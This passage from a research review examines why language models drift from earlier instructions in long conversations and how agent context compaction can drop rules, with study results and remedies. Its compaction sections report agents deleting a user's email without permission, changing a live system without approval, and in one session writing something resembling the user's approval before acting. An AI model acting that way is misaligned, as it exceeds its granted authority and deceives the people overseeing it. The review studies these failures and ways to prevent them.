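| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| End with "[AUDIT-OK]" | 100 → 100 | 43 → 87 | 47 → 33 | 100 → 100 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 77 → 63 | 60 → 10 | 100 → 100 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
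| No headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| Never use "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |

Gamage concludes that models follow prohibitions less as a conversation gets longer but continue to follow requirements. In the clearest case, Mistral Large 3 included the incident number in every report, but its compliance with the rule against bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25.

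The table supports a narrower conclusion, because most of the decline comes from the rule against bullet points, and some from the rule against code blocks in Mistral. Compliance with the other three prohibitions was at least 87% at every depth. Qwen usually failed to add the required closing mark, and Nemotron followed all three requirements more often as the conversation went on. In the experiment described earlier, Claude Code left out a required comment more and more often.

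How strongly a rule goes against a model's habits may matter more than whether it is a prohibition. Models often use bullet points in technical reports, but they can easily avoid the word "however". Gamage tried to control for difficulty by comparing the rule against bullet points with the rule to include the incident number, rating both as hard. But copying a fixed number seems much easier than suppressing a habit throughout a long report.

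Without added material, the share of reports that broke at least one rule was higher at turn 25 than at turn 5 in seven of the 12 models. It rose from 3% to 47% in Llama 3.3 70B and from 27% to 83% in Mistral. It fell from 10% to 3% in GPT-4.1, and Gemma 4 broke no rules at either turn.

### Competing text or imitation

Gamage also tested the effect of extra text by adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all. At turn 5, the descriptions reduced compliance with the rule against bullet points from 73% to 50% in Mistral, from 77% to 43% in Nemotron and from 60% to 10% in Qwen. By turn 25, Mistral's compliance was 20% with or without the descriptions. Many chat formats put tool descriptions before the conversation, where they lengthen the input without moving the rules further from the answer.

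As a control, two other models received equally complex but neutral descriptions of monitoring tools. Length accounted for 38% of the effect of the cloud tools in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. The rest came from the content of the descriptions. This agrees with the earlier finding that the content of intervening text matters more than its amount, and counts against the explanation that instructions fade because more text dilutes them.

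Gamage still considers dilution the main cause. On this account, a prohibition must suppress a habit at every step, and it loses influence as the context fills with other text. A requirement depends less on the original rule, because the model can copy the required text from its recent replies.

The model's imitation of its own earlier replies might be enough to explain the whole pattern. A reply that begins with "STATUS:" sets an example for the next one, while a reply without bullet points doesn't show that there is a rule against them. Once the model has used bullet points, it has an example of breaking the rule that it may imitate. Compliance could then decline steadily even if attention to the rule never changed.

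Gamage objects that imitation should have made the requirements reliable from turn 5, when Nemotron often missed them. But examples take several turns to accumulate. Nemotron's improvement from 37% to 100% on the incident number is what we would expect from imitation, whereas dilution should have caused a decline. Qwen's trouble with the closing mark is also consistent with imitation, because most of its earlier replies probably lacked the mark too.

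Comparing conversations with and without the added tools doesn't settle the question either. Gamage treats them as having the same history, but they shared only the user's script. The models wrote several replies with the tools already present, so early mistakes could have led to later ones in those conversations too.

The data therefore don't distinguish between the two explanations, as Gamage acknowledges. Researchers could do so by testing a model at turn 25 after a history of replies that all obey the rules. If compliance still fell as the conversation got longer, imitation of past mistakes could not be the reason.

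Earlier replies in French would support the French instruction, but a single reply in English would set the opposite example.

### Tasks revealed over several turns

The best-known evidence that models do worse in conversations comes from instructions revealed a piece at a time, rather than from complete instructions given many turns earlier. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split 600 instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. A mathematics problem might begin with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and give the numbers in later turns. The 15 models tested scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once.

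When all the pieces came in one message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording did little harm. When the pieces were spread over several messages, the models mainly lost consistency. Their 90th-percentile score over repeated attempts at a task fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled.

Distance explains this loss poorly, because two turns were enough to cause it. Laban and colleagues found that models often answered before they had all the information, filled the gaps with guesses and then relied too much on their own wrong answers. They also tried repeating the earlier pieces of information, at every turn or only in a final message. The table shows average scores on four of the six tasks.

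| Model | Whole instruction | Pieces in one message | One piece per turn | Earlier pieces repeated every turn | All pieces repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Repeating all the requirements in the final message recovered only about half of the loss. They were then right next to the answer, so distance can't explain the other half. The conversation still contained the model's earlier attempts.

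*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) argues that models perform worse in multi-turn conversations because they misunderstand what the user wants, not because they lose ability. Rewriting the user's messages as explicit instructions significantly reduced the drop in performance. This also suggests that the cause is early misunderstandings rather than fading instructions.

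### Removing the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested directly whether a model's earlier replies do harm. They replayed conversations of the same kind, keeping the user's messages but replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". Over 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the change raised the final score by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

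On a subset of 264 conversations, they also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The gain was 0.068 with these long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones, even though the short ones brought the user's earlier messages much closer to the final answer. The harm therefore came from the content of the replies rather than the distance they added. However, no reply could exceed 1,000 tokens, so the result may not hold at 20,000.

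They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the final result. This probably overstates the influence of single replies, because each conversation got about six new attempts and some might have gone better by chance.

In ordinary conversations, the model's earlier replies often add little. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations, one-sentence summaries of those replies often worked as well as the full text, while using about an eighth of the context. In 36.4% of cases, the user's message made sense without any of the earlier conversation. When models did use their earlier replies, they sometimes carried over errors, made-up facts or quirks of style.

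But deleting all of a model's replies also causes problems. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) gives the example of a support agent that wrongly assumes a customer has no prepaid balance. The mistake keeps affecting later answers even after the customer corrects it. Deleting the agent's replies removes the mistake, but it also removes the record that the agent has already recommended restarting the device, so the agent recommends it again. In *Rhea*, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead store standing instructions separately from the rest of the conversation, an approach discussed in a later section.

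### One rule over fifty turns

Unlike these experiments, *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tracked a single rule over a long conversation. The rules, such as "Don't use any pronouns", came from real conversations. A simulated user asked 50 questions related to one person's daily life, and another model judged whether each answer followed the rule.

With one rule given at the start, accuracy fell by an average of 26% between the first and last turns. The best of the 11 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost no more than 12%. Some of the average loss may have occurred simply because the model could no longer see the rule. The software dropped the oldest messages when a conversation outgrew a model's context window, and the rule was in the first one.

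In another condition, the user replaced the rule with a new one every ten turns. Accuracy returned to its initial level each time, even at turn 41. A model can therefore follow a new rule even late in a long conversation. Its accuracy depends on how long ago the rule appeared, or how much has happened since.

Accuracy often fell faster after a new rule replaced the first one than it had after the first rule was given. The model may have been imitating its earlier replies, many of which did not follow the new rule. The larger amount of competing text could also explain the faster drop.

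Adding rules lowered accuracy much more than replacing them did. When the user gave one rule at the start and added two more later, average accuracy fell by 63%. Much of this drop comes from a stricter test, because an answer counted as correct only if it followed every active rule.

### Pressure and changes of plan

Users often ask for things that make an earlier rule harder to follow. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026), a revised version of the study of research briefs mentioned earlier, compared such requests with neutral turns. Seven models developed proposals from 38 briefs, each with strict limits. In some conversations the user said only "Continue" between the first and last turns, while in others the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or another component.

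Extra turns without pressure seem to have barely reduced adherence to the limits. On a scale from 0 to 4, adherence averaged 3.77 in proposals written in one turn, 3.66 in neutral conversations, and 3.45 after six turns with pressure. A stricter judge scored one of the models in the neutral condition, which probably lowered that average. When the same judges scored the neutral and pressured conversations, pressure lowered adherence by about 0.33, roughly the entire gap between one turn and six turns with pressure.

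The effect of pressure varied greatly between models. GPT-5.4 correctly restated the limits but failed to fully respect them in 7.9% of conversations with pressure, compared with 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B, in ratings by the main judge, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of these failures stretched a limit rather than clearly breaking it. Adherence stopped falling after the second turn, although the proposals kept getting more complicated.

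Models also do worse when the user changes the task. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested conversations in which users add details, revise earlier ones or switch to a different request. Accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with the same problem in a single turn. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 also did worse as the sequence of changes became more complex. The more complex sequences had more turns, so this comparison can't separate the effect of changing the task from that of a longer conversation.

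### Losses that level off

In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test based on real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, then stayed around 60. If distance steadily weakened instructions, the score should have kept falling. Follow-up questions may also be harder than first ones, which could explain the early drop.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue more generally that drift settles at a stable level. They measured how much the predictions of three small or medium-sized open models differed from GPT-4.1's over conversations of about eight to ten turns. In one task, the models had to keep to three bullet points in an academic tone while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. The difference fluctuated but did not keep growing.

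To show that something pulls the models back, they related each change in the difference $D_t$ to its current size:

$$D_{t+1}-D_t=a+b\,D_t$$

When $b$ is negative, large differences tend to shrink, and they settle at a level of $-a/b$. For Llama-3.1-8B, $a$ was 29.2 and $b$ was −1.43, so this level was 20.4.

But random variation around a fixed level also gives a negative $b$. If $D_t$ is a constant plus independent noise, an unusually high value will on average return all the way to the constant at the next turn, so $b$ is −1. The estimate for Llama-3.1-70B was −1.05. The results are good evidence against runaway drift over these few turns, but they are not good evidence that a force corrects drift. A model can also differ from GPT-4.1 without breaking any instruction.

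### Stable adherence in newer models

*When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models keep following an instruction as a conversation goes on. Zhu and Yuan gave seven models one lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, then continued the conversation on related subjects without mentioning the rule again. An answer counted only if it followed the rule and dealt with the current request. The average score was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12, with no steady decline in between.

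| Model | Turn 3 | Turn 7 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 92 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92 | 88 | 88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64 | 63 | 54 |

Each score comes from about 25 tests, so a single answer changes it by about 4 points. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a marked decline, and even that is doubtful, because 25 tests can't produce a score of 63% or 54%.

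Zhu and Yuan also tested the other six models in longer conversations, using rules about numbers, format and logic. Compliance was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. The drop at turn 50 is only a few answers out of 72. At that turn, the models could always restate the rules about numbers but followed them only 79.2% of the time. All five failures involved counting something within the answer, which is difficult at any distance.

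In the main test, models could correctly restate the rule in 70 of the 79 cases where they failed, which again counts against forgetting as the usual cause. But 47 of those failures came from Gemini, and the count included answers that followed the rule but handled the request badly. The study's breakdown by type of rule also conflicts with its overall scores, so it can't show whether prohibitions or requirements last longer.

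These results look much better than those from *SEQUOR*, probably in part because most of the models are stronger. The models tested are from the first half of 2026 and are older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The number of turns is also a poor measure of distance, because fifty short exchanges can contain less text than the single report in the running example.

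## Agents that summarise their own history

An agent that writes software or sorts an inbox can use several hundred thousand tokens on one task. Many models' context windows are smaller than that, so agents rely on compaction, in which a model replaces earlier text with a summary. Like cache eviction, compaction can remove an old instruction entirely.

### How compaction works

The software that runs the agent counts tokens and starts compaction at a set threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the context window. Some developers compact earlier because quality drops with long inputs. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* and *Slipstream* (2026) both give this reason for keeping the context small.

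The software then gives a model, usually the one doing the task, the history followed by a request to summarise it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two such requests. Anthropic's default asks for anything that would help to continue the task, such as the current state and next steps, and doesn't mention rules. The one used in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, has a separate heading for the user's constraints and preferences. In the paper's tests, models reduced about 100,000 tokens of history to between 350 and 860.

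The summary then replaces the history. The agent's next input typically consists of the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some systems also keep the last few turns word for word. OpenAI's service returns the compacted history in encrypted form, so a developer can't read it to check whether a rule is still there.

Suppose a user writes, "Restore the payment service, but wait for my approval before you change anything live." The agent reads logs for three hours, finds that the last update broke the database connection, and tests the previous version. The window is now nearly full, and the model writes this summary:

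> My goal is to restore the payment service, which failed because the last update broke the database connection. I have tested the previous version and will switch back to it next.

Everything in this invented summary is accurate, but it shortens "restore the service, but wait for approval" to "restore the service". The agent therefore has no reason to wait when it reads the summary and the instruction to continue.

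A summary can also distort an instruction. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log, except that they had not meditated today. The summary turned this into a decision to leave out meditation. The agent deleted that line instead of changing the answer to "no", and failed the task in two of three runs.

### Which rules summaries lose

Salle and colleagues had coding agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no building on the original program. Although the summary prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93.

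A rule that one summary omits is unlikely to reappear in the next, so losses should accumulate. But part of this rise may come from differences in which models wrote the earlier and later summaries. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. The GPT models also compacted more often, so they probably wrote most of the later summaries.

Test scores don't reveal the loss of the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether the software compacted the history at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but the rules appeared only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues also found that the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules can't explain why they started.

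In 44 real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of 269 user constraints. They lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build (like "restore the service"), but 36% of the instructions about how to work (like "wait for my approval") and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

The request for a summary comes at the end of the history, so a rule's distance from the end affects whether the summary keeps it. Wang and colleagues placed a rule in agent histories of about 100,000 tokens and had the open model gpt-oss-120b summarise them with OpenClaw's prompt. The summary kept the rule 36% of the time when it was in the first user message, 57% when it was in the middle and 80% when it was in the last user message. Halving the history raised the figure for the first message to 59% but left the figure for the last almost unchanged, at 81%.

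A model might also assume that an old rule has expired, even though the rules began with "For the rest of this session", because Wang and colleagues made each history by joining about seven separate jobs. Retention also varied with the model and the kind of text. With the same prompt and histories of 220,000 tokens, GPT-5.4-mini kept 88% of rules in agent histories, 98% in research sessions and only 7% in long chats.

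### What agents do after losing a rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each of nine tasks began with a rule, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Five tasks used company rules, such as sending no email outside the company or spending no more than $100, and four used safety norms, such as not deleting a production database. The agent model also wrote the summary, within a tight word limit, and a program checked the agent's final action.

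None of the seven models broke the rule when it was still in the full history. The table shows how often they took the forbidden action in two other conditions. Each percentage is based on 27 runs.

| Model | No rule given | Rule given, then compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 19 |
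| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 |
| All seven | 47 | 30 |

DeepSeek and Kimi did worse after compaction than when they were given no rule. Chen suggests that the summary makes the pending task look normal, but there were so few runs that the difference may be due to chance. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules but by only 6 for safety norms, which models often follow without being told.

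Three tests suggest that leaving the rule out of the summary caused the violations. Agents broke the rule in none of the 18 runs where judges found it in the summary, and in 40% of the 63 runs where it was missing. When Chen edited the summaries given to GLM-5.1, the model broke the rule in 60% of runs with the rule omitted and in none with it put back. GLM-5.1 also never broke the rule when it had an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens.

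In the third test, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it. With GLM's summaries, agents broke company rules in 7% to 13% of runs. With DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke them in 93% of runs, GLM in 53% and Claude in 33%. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent, but the differences between agents given DeepSeek's summaries show that the agent matters too.

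Shorter summaries also lost the rule more often. As Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

### Keeping rules outside the summary

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, stores the rules separately and inserts them word for word after every compaction. This reduced violations to 0% in all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It still worked when the software also pinned 15 irrelevant rules. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

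If the software leaves the system prompt out of compaction, the rules in it already have this protection. Chen found that compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in such a prompt, but raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the rule was in a user message. Compaction would therefore not remove "Answer only in French" from such a system prompt, but it might remove it from a user's message.

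Pinning requires software to recognise which sentences are lasting rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message and keep a list of rules in its own words. The list captured 90% to 95% of the rules, and adding it after the summary raised compliance from about 54% to 93–96%. Asking the summariser to preserve every lasting rule helped less. In long chats, that instruction raised the share of rules kept from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b, and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3-30B.

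### Lost content, not compaction itself

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated compaction from the loss of rules. They gave five models urgent tasks in simulated workplaces, such as dealing with a failed software update or buying from a supplier. A forbidden action became available during the task, but the agent could always finish properly without it. The researchers counted a loss of control only if the agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect in the simulation.

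| What the agent read | Runs with loss of control |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary with the rules | 0% |
| Summary without the rules | 87% |

Each figure comes from 100 runs across the same four tasks. Both summaries replaced the history at the same point, but only one led to violations, so compaction alone can't be the cause. Distance can't explain the difference either, because the histories were short and a summary without the rules leaves no instruction for distance to weaken.

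One task resembles the invented example. The operator asked for a plan to return to an earlier software version, but told the agent not to carry it out and to wait for the person in charge if a check failed. When the check failed, the agent asked that person for permission if its summary included these rules, but the same model changed the live system itself if the summary left them out.

The 87% does not show how often compaction causes loss of control in practice, because the researchers deliberately left the rules out of the summaries and chose four tasks with high violation rates. Across all ten tasks in the wider experiment, the violation rate without the rules was 62%. In the example, the summary also changed the goal from preparing a plan to recovering the service, which may have encouraged the agent to act.

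In a separate experiment with six other tasks, agents with the rules intact still broke them in 9.3% of runs where a forbidden action was available. Removing the rules raised the rate to 55%.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email without permission. In her account, which Willison quotes, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" when that happened. The Fortune column *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) also reported that her inbox was too large for the safeguards she had used in the test.

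Yue's explanation is plausible, but she was not certain it was complete. Another user suggested that she might have given the agent other instructions to be proactive. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she replied that she had deleted all those she could find but might have missed something. The agent also kept going after she repeatedly told it to stop. Those messages were recent, so the loss of an old instruction can't explain why it didn't follow them.

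Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The agent had to suggest deletions but wait for permission, and the software compacted the agent's history once it passed 100,000 tokens. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions, although the user had only told it to continue. In 28 of those 30, the summary omitted the rule about waiting for permission. In total, 75 of the 100 sessions had a summary without the rule, even though OpenClaw prompts the model to include constraints.

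The 100 sessions continued from only 20 different histories, so they are weaker evidence than 100 independent sessions would be. The study also had no group that continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted email in 13 sessions. In one of them, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it, a failure that neither distance nor a missing rule can explain.

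### A distant rule or a missing one

Keeping the full history preserves a rule but leaves it far from the agent's next step, where it may lose its effect, as in the earlier experiments on prohibitions. Compaction brings the rule within a few hundred tokens of that step if the summary includes it.

Wang and colleagues tested both failures. They put one of 15 rules at the start of a 100,000-token agent history, then asked a question with two possible responses, only one of which followed the rule. The table shows how often three models chose that response. gpt-oss-120b wrote all the summaries, using Anthropic's prompt.

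| Model | Full history, no rule | Full history, rule at the start | Summary of that history | Summary, with the rule added after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.1 | 65.1 | 58.5 | 98.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 44.5 | 45.7 | 59.8 | 99.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 37.9 | 39.3 | 45.8 | 99.4 |

With the full history in context, a rule at its start had almost no effect on Qwen and Gemma. They followed the rule more often after compaction, which summarises the history, even though only 18.5% of the summaries included the rule. For gpt-oss-120b, compaction reduced compliance more than keeping the full history did.

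A simple calculation shows why the models differ. Let $c_{\text{none}}$ be compliance without the rule, $c_{\text{far}}$ compliance with the rule at the start of the full history, and $c_{\text{near}}$ compliance with the rule after the summary. If a share $s$ of summaries keeps the rule, expected compliance after compaction is $s\,c_{\text{near}}+(1-s)\,c_{\text{none}}$. This exceeds $c_{\text{far}}$ when

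$$s>\frac{c_{\text{far}}-c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{near}}-c_{\text{none}}}$$

On these figures, summaries have to retain the rule more than 36% of the time to help gpt-oss-120b, but only about 2% of the time to help Qwen or Gemma. This assumes that, without the rule, a model would comply as often after a summary as after a full history.

The two-option questions may understate how well a model follows a distant rule. In a test with six of the rules, where gpt-oss-120b could respond freely and use tools, it complied 73.4% of the time with the full history, 31.8% after compaction, and 27.8% without the rule. At these rates, a summary would have to keep the rule about 63% of the time to do better than the full history.

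These results don't isolate the effect of distance, because adding the rule after the summary also gives the model a much shorter input. A test with the rule at the end of the full history would separate the two effects. For the three models, 100,000 tokens is also most of the context window, and they are weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

In the experiments by Chen and the three-way comparison by Ying and colleagues, agents with the full history always obeyed the rule, so compaction could only make compliance worse. Those histories were too short to show whether a good summary would help an agent whose instruction lies 100,000 tokens back.

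## What reduces the loss, and at what cost

Pinning a rule outside the summary helps when compaction would otherwise delete it. Other remedies are for rules that remain in the input but have too little effect. Some move the instruction closer to the answer or shorten the input, and others make the model attend more to the instruction. A successful remedy can also be evidence about the cause of the loss, but most remedies change several things at once, so it is often unclear which change helped.

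### Putting the instruction last

The simplest way to remove the distance is to put the instruction after the text. In *Instruction Position Matters in Sequence Generation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two families of open models, LLaMA and BLOOMZ, on translation and summarisation. They used two versions of the training data, one with the instruction before the input and one with it after.

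Putting the instruction last required no extra data and raised the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score for translating English into Chinese from 23.8 to 30.5 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The 13-billion-parameter model gained only 0.5 points. The largest gain, 9.7 points, came in translation between language pairs the models had not been trained on, where they depend more on the instruction to know which language to write.

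Distance is a doubtful explanation for these gains because the translation inputs were usually only a sentence or two long. The researchers also changed the order in both training and testing, so the gains don't show that moving an instruction helps a model trained in the usual way. The earlier tests on such models gave mixed results, and some models did better when the request came first and could influence how they processed the text.

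Liu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument, using Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a response in two ways. One formula has a term for how well the response reveals the instruction, which they link to putting the instruction last. The other has a term for how well the response covers the input, which they link to putting the instruction first. But both formulas are valid for either order, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one order over the other.

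### Repeating the whole prompt

A system prompt has to come first, but software can repeat it later. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested the simplest form of repetition, sending the entire prompt twice in a row, on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

When the models answered without reasoning first, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and never significantly reduced it. In the most extreme case, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at giving the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 tests and hurt in one, perhaps because their reasoning often began by restating the question.

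Repeating the whole prompt doesn't reduce instruction distance. In the running example, the second copy of "Answer only in French" would still be separated from the answer by 20,000 tokens of English, and the first copy would be 40,000 tokens back. Leviathan and colleagues instead attribute the gains to attention. Tokens early in a prompt can't attend to what follows, but every token in the second copy can attend to the whole of the first. Gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as this explanation predicts. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which repeating only the question brought no gain.

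Full repetition doubles the size of the key-value cache and roughly quadruples the attention computation over the prompt. For Llama-3-70B, the cache in the running example would grow from 6.6 to 13.1 gigabytes. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested repeating only the tokens that a model predicts least accurately, because the surrounding text is least likely to contain the information in those tokens. The table shows the results for the small model Qwen2.5-3B on RULER, a set of artificial long-input tasks.

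| Input | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt once | 77.7 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| Whole prompt twice | 79.2 | 82.3 | 72.3 |
| Prompt plus selected tokens | 80.0 | 83.8 | 73.2 |

The small gain from full repetition had disappeared by 16,000 tokens. On seven tests with shorter prompts, repeating selected tokens worked almost as well as repeating everything (68.3, compared with 68.5 for full repetition and 66.9 for none). Selective repetition used 59% of the cache and 79% of the computation that full repetition needed.

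Widjaja and colleagues have to train a small extra network for each model so that choosing the tokens takes little compute. The network selects surprising words rather than rules, and a long report contains many names and numbers that are harder to predict than an instruction about French. Repeating only the instruction's five tokens would add less than 2 megabytes to the cache, but the software would have to identify them first.

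### Short reminders

In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) tested a reminder at the end of the prompt. The prompts combined a formatting rule, such as writing in capital letters, with an extra task such as trivia, arithmetic or summarising a news article. Three models followed the rule in 86% to 89% of responses without the extra task and in 67% to 88% with it. Compliance was 90% to 100% when Mittal put the rule under a heading that called it important and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions.

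The reminder may not be the reason compliance improved, because the new prompts also added a heading and left out the writing task that originally came with the rule. The model therefore had one task instead of two, which may be why compliance often exceeded the level measured without any extra work.

Accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions was also 6 to 10 points lower when the prompt contained a formatting rule and a reminder than when it contained neither. Mittal did not report accuracy with the rule alone, so the rule alone may have caused the whole drop.

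Software can add reminders to a conversation as the system prompt gets further away. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages. The four models also rated how strongly the symptoms showed. The table shows how much three kinds of reminder reduced the drift.

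| Reminder | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Two sentences asking the model to remember its role | 22–27% |
| The full description of the role | 35–38% |
| A correction written for the behaviour that had changed | 87% |

Repeating the full description right before a reply left most of the drift in place. This is weaker evidence than it seems against distance as the cause, because the software removed each reminder after one reply, and on the fixed schedule only 3 of the student's 14 replies had one. Waiting to give a reminder until drift appeared worked no better than the fixed schedule.

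The tailored corrections had an unfair advantage. The model that wrote them was given the student's ratings on the same scale the researchers used to measure drift, so it could correct exactly what the raters measured. This method also takes the most computation, because the four models have to rate the conversation as it happens and one of them then has to write the correction.

The wording of a reminder may matter more than its frequency. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied changes in how models write during long coding sessions. The effect of restating the session's original goal word for word faded over the next 100 messages. An inserted exchange with the relevant instruction and an example of the desired format stayed effective over the same distance, and repeating it every 30 messages added little. The goal described what to build rather than how to write, so restating it may have had little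 bearing on the model's writing. The lasting effect of the inserted exchange is evidence against the idea that instructions weaken steadily with distance, although the model's own replies may have helped sustain the effect by serving as examples.

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes software that sends the agent a short reminder when a particular rule becomes relevant, such as running the tests after editing code. Repeating the whole system prompt would use tokens on rules that don't apply at that moment. In early experiments, agents followed reminders more often when the software sent them as user messages than as system messages. Both kinds were recent, so distance can't explain the difference.

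### Reciting the evidence first

A model can shorten a long input itself before solving a problem. Du and colleagues asked models to copy out everything relevant to a problem, then gave them only the copied passage and the problem in a new prompt. The table shows Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems, with essays as filler between the evidence and the question.

| Filler tokens | Ordinary prompt | Recite, then solve |
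|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.6 | 76.2 |
| 3,750 | 49.3 | 71.4 |
| 7,500 | 43.4 | 66.7 |
| 15,000 | 41.6 | 69.1 |
| 26,250 | 35.5 | 66.7 |

With 26,250 tokens of filler, reciting first nearly doubled the model's accuracy. It also added 5.6 points without any filler, so part of the gain is unrelated to length. The drop in accuracy as filler grows is therefore a better measure of the benefit. Accuracy dropped 35.1 points with the ordinary prompt and 9.5 with reciting, so reciting prevented almost three-quarters of the loss.

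GPT-4o gained less, partly because it had lost less accuracy to begin with. On two sets of RULER questions about documents, its largest improvement was 4 points, from 68.4% to 72.4% at 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens it gained 2.2 points on one set and nothing on the other. It gained about 2 points on each set at only 4,000 tokens, which again suggests that reciting helps for reasons other than length.

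The method removes distance, dilution and distracting text at once, so we can't tell from its success which of them caused the loss. Like the earlier recitation check, it does show that the model could still get most of the information it needed from the long input.

Reciting adds a step in which the model processes the full input and writes out the relevant parts. It also fails when the model can't find those parts, because the second prompt contains only what the model wrote out. Du and colleagues left open models out of the RULER comparison because retrieval errors made them do worse than with an ordinary prompt.

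A model asked to copy everything relevant to sightseeing in London might leave out the French instruction, so the software would have to ask separately for any standing instructions or add them to the second prompt directly.

### Forcing more attention onto the system prompt

Li and colleagues tried to counter drift by changing the attention weights directly. Their method, split-softmax, first adds up the weights that a head gives to the system prompt. If this total is $\pi$, it raises it to $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and reduces all other weights so that they still sum to one:

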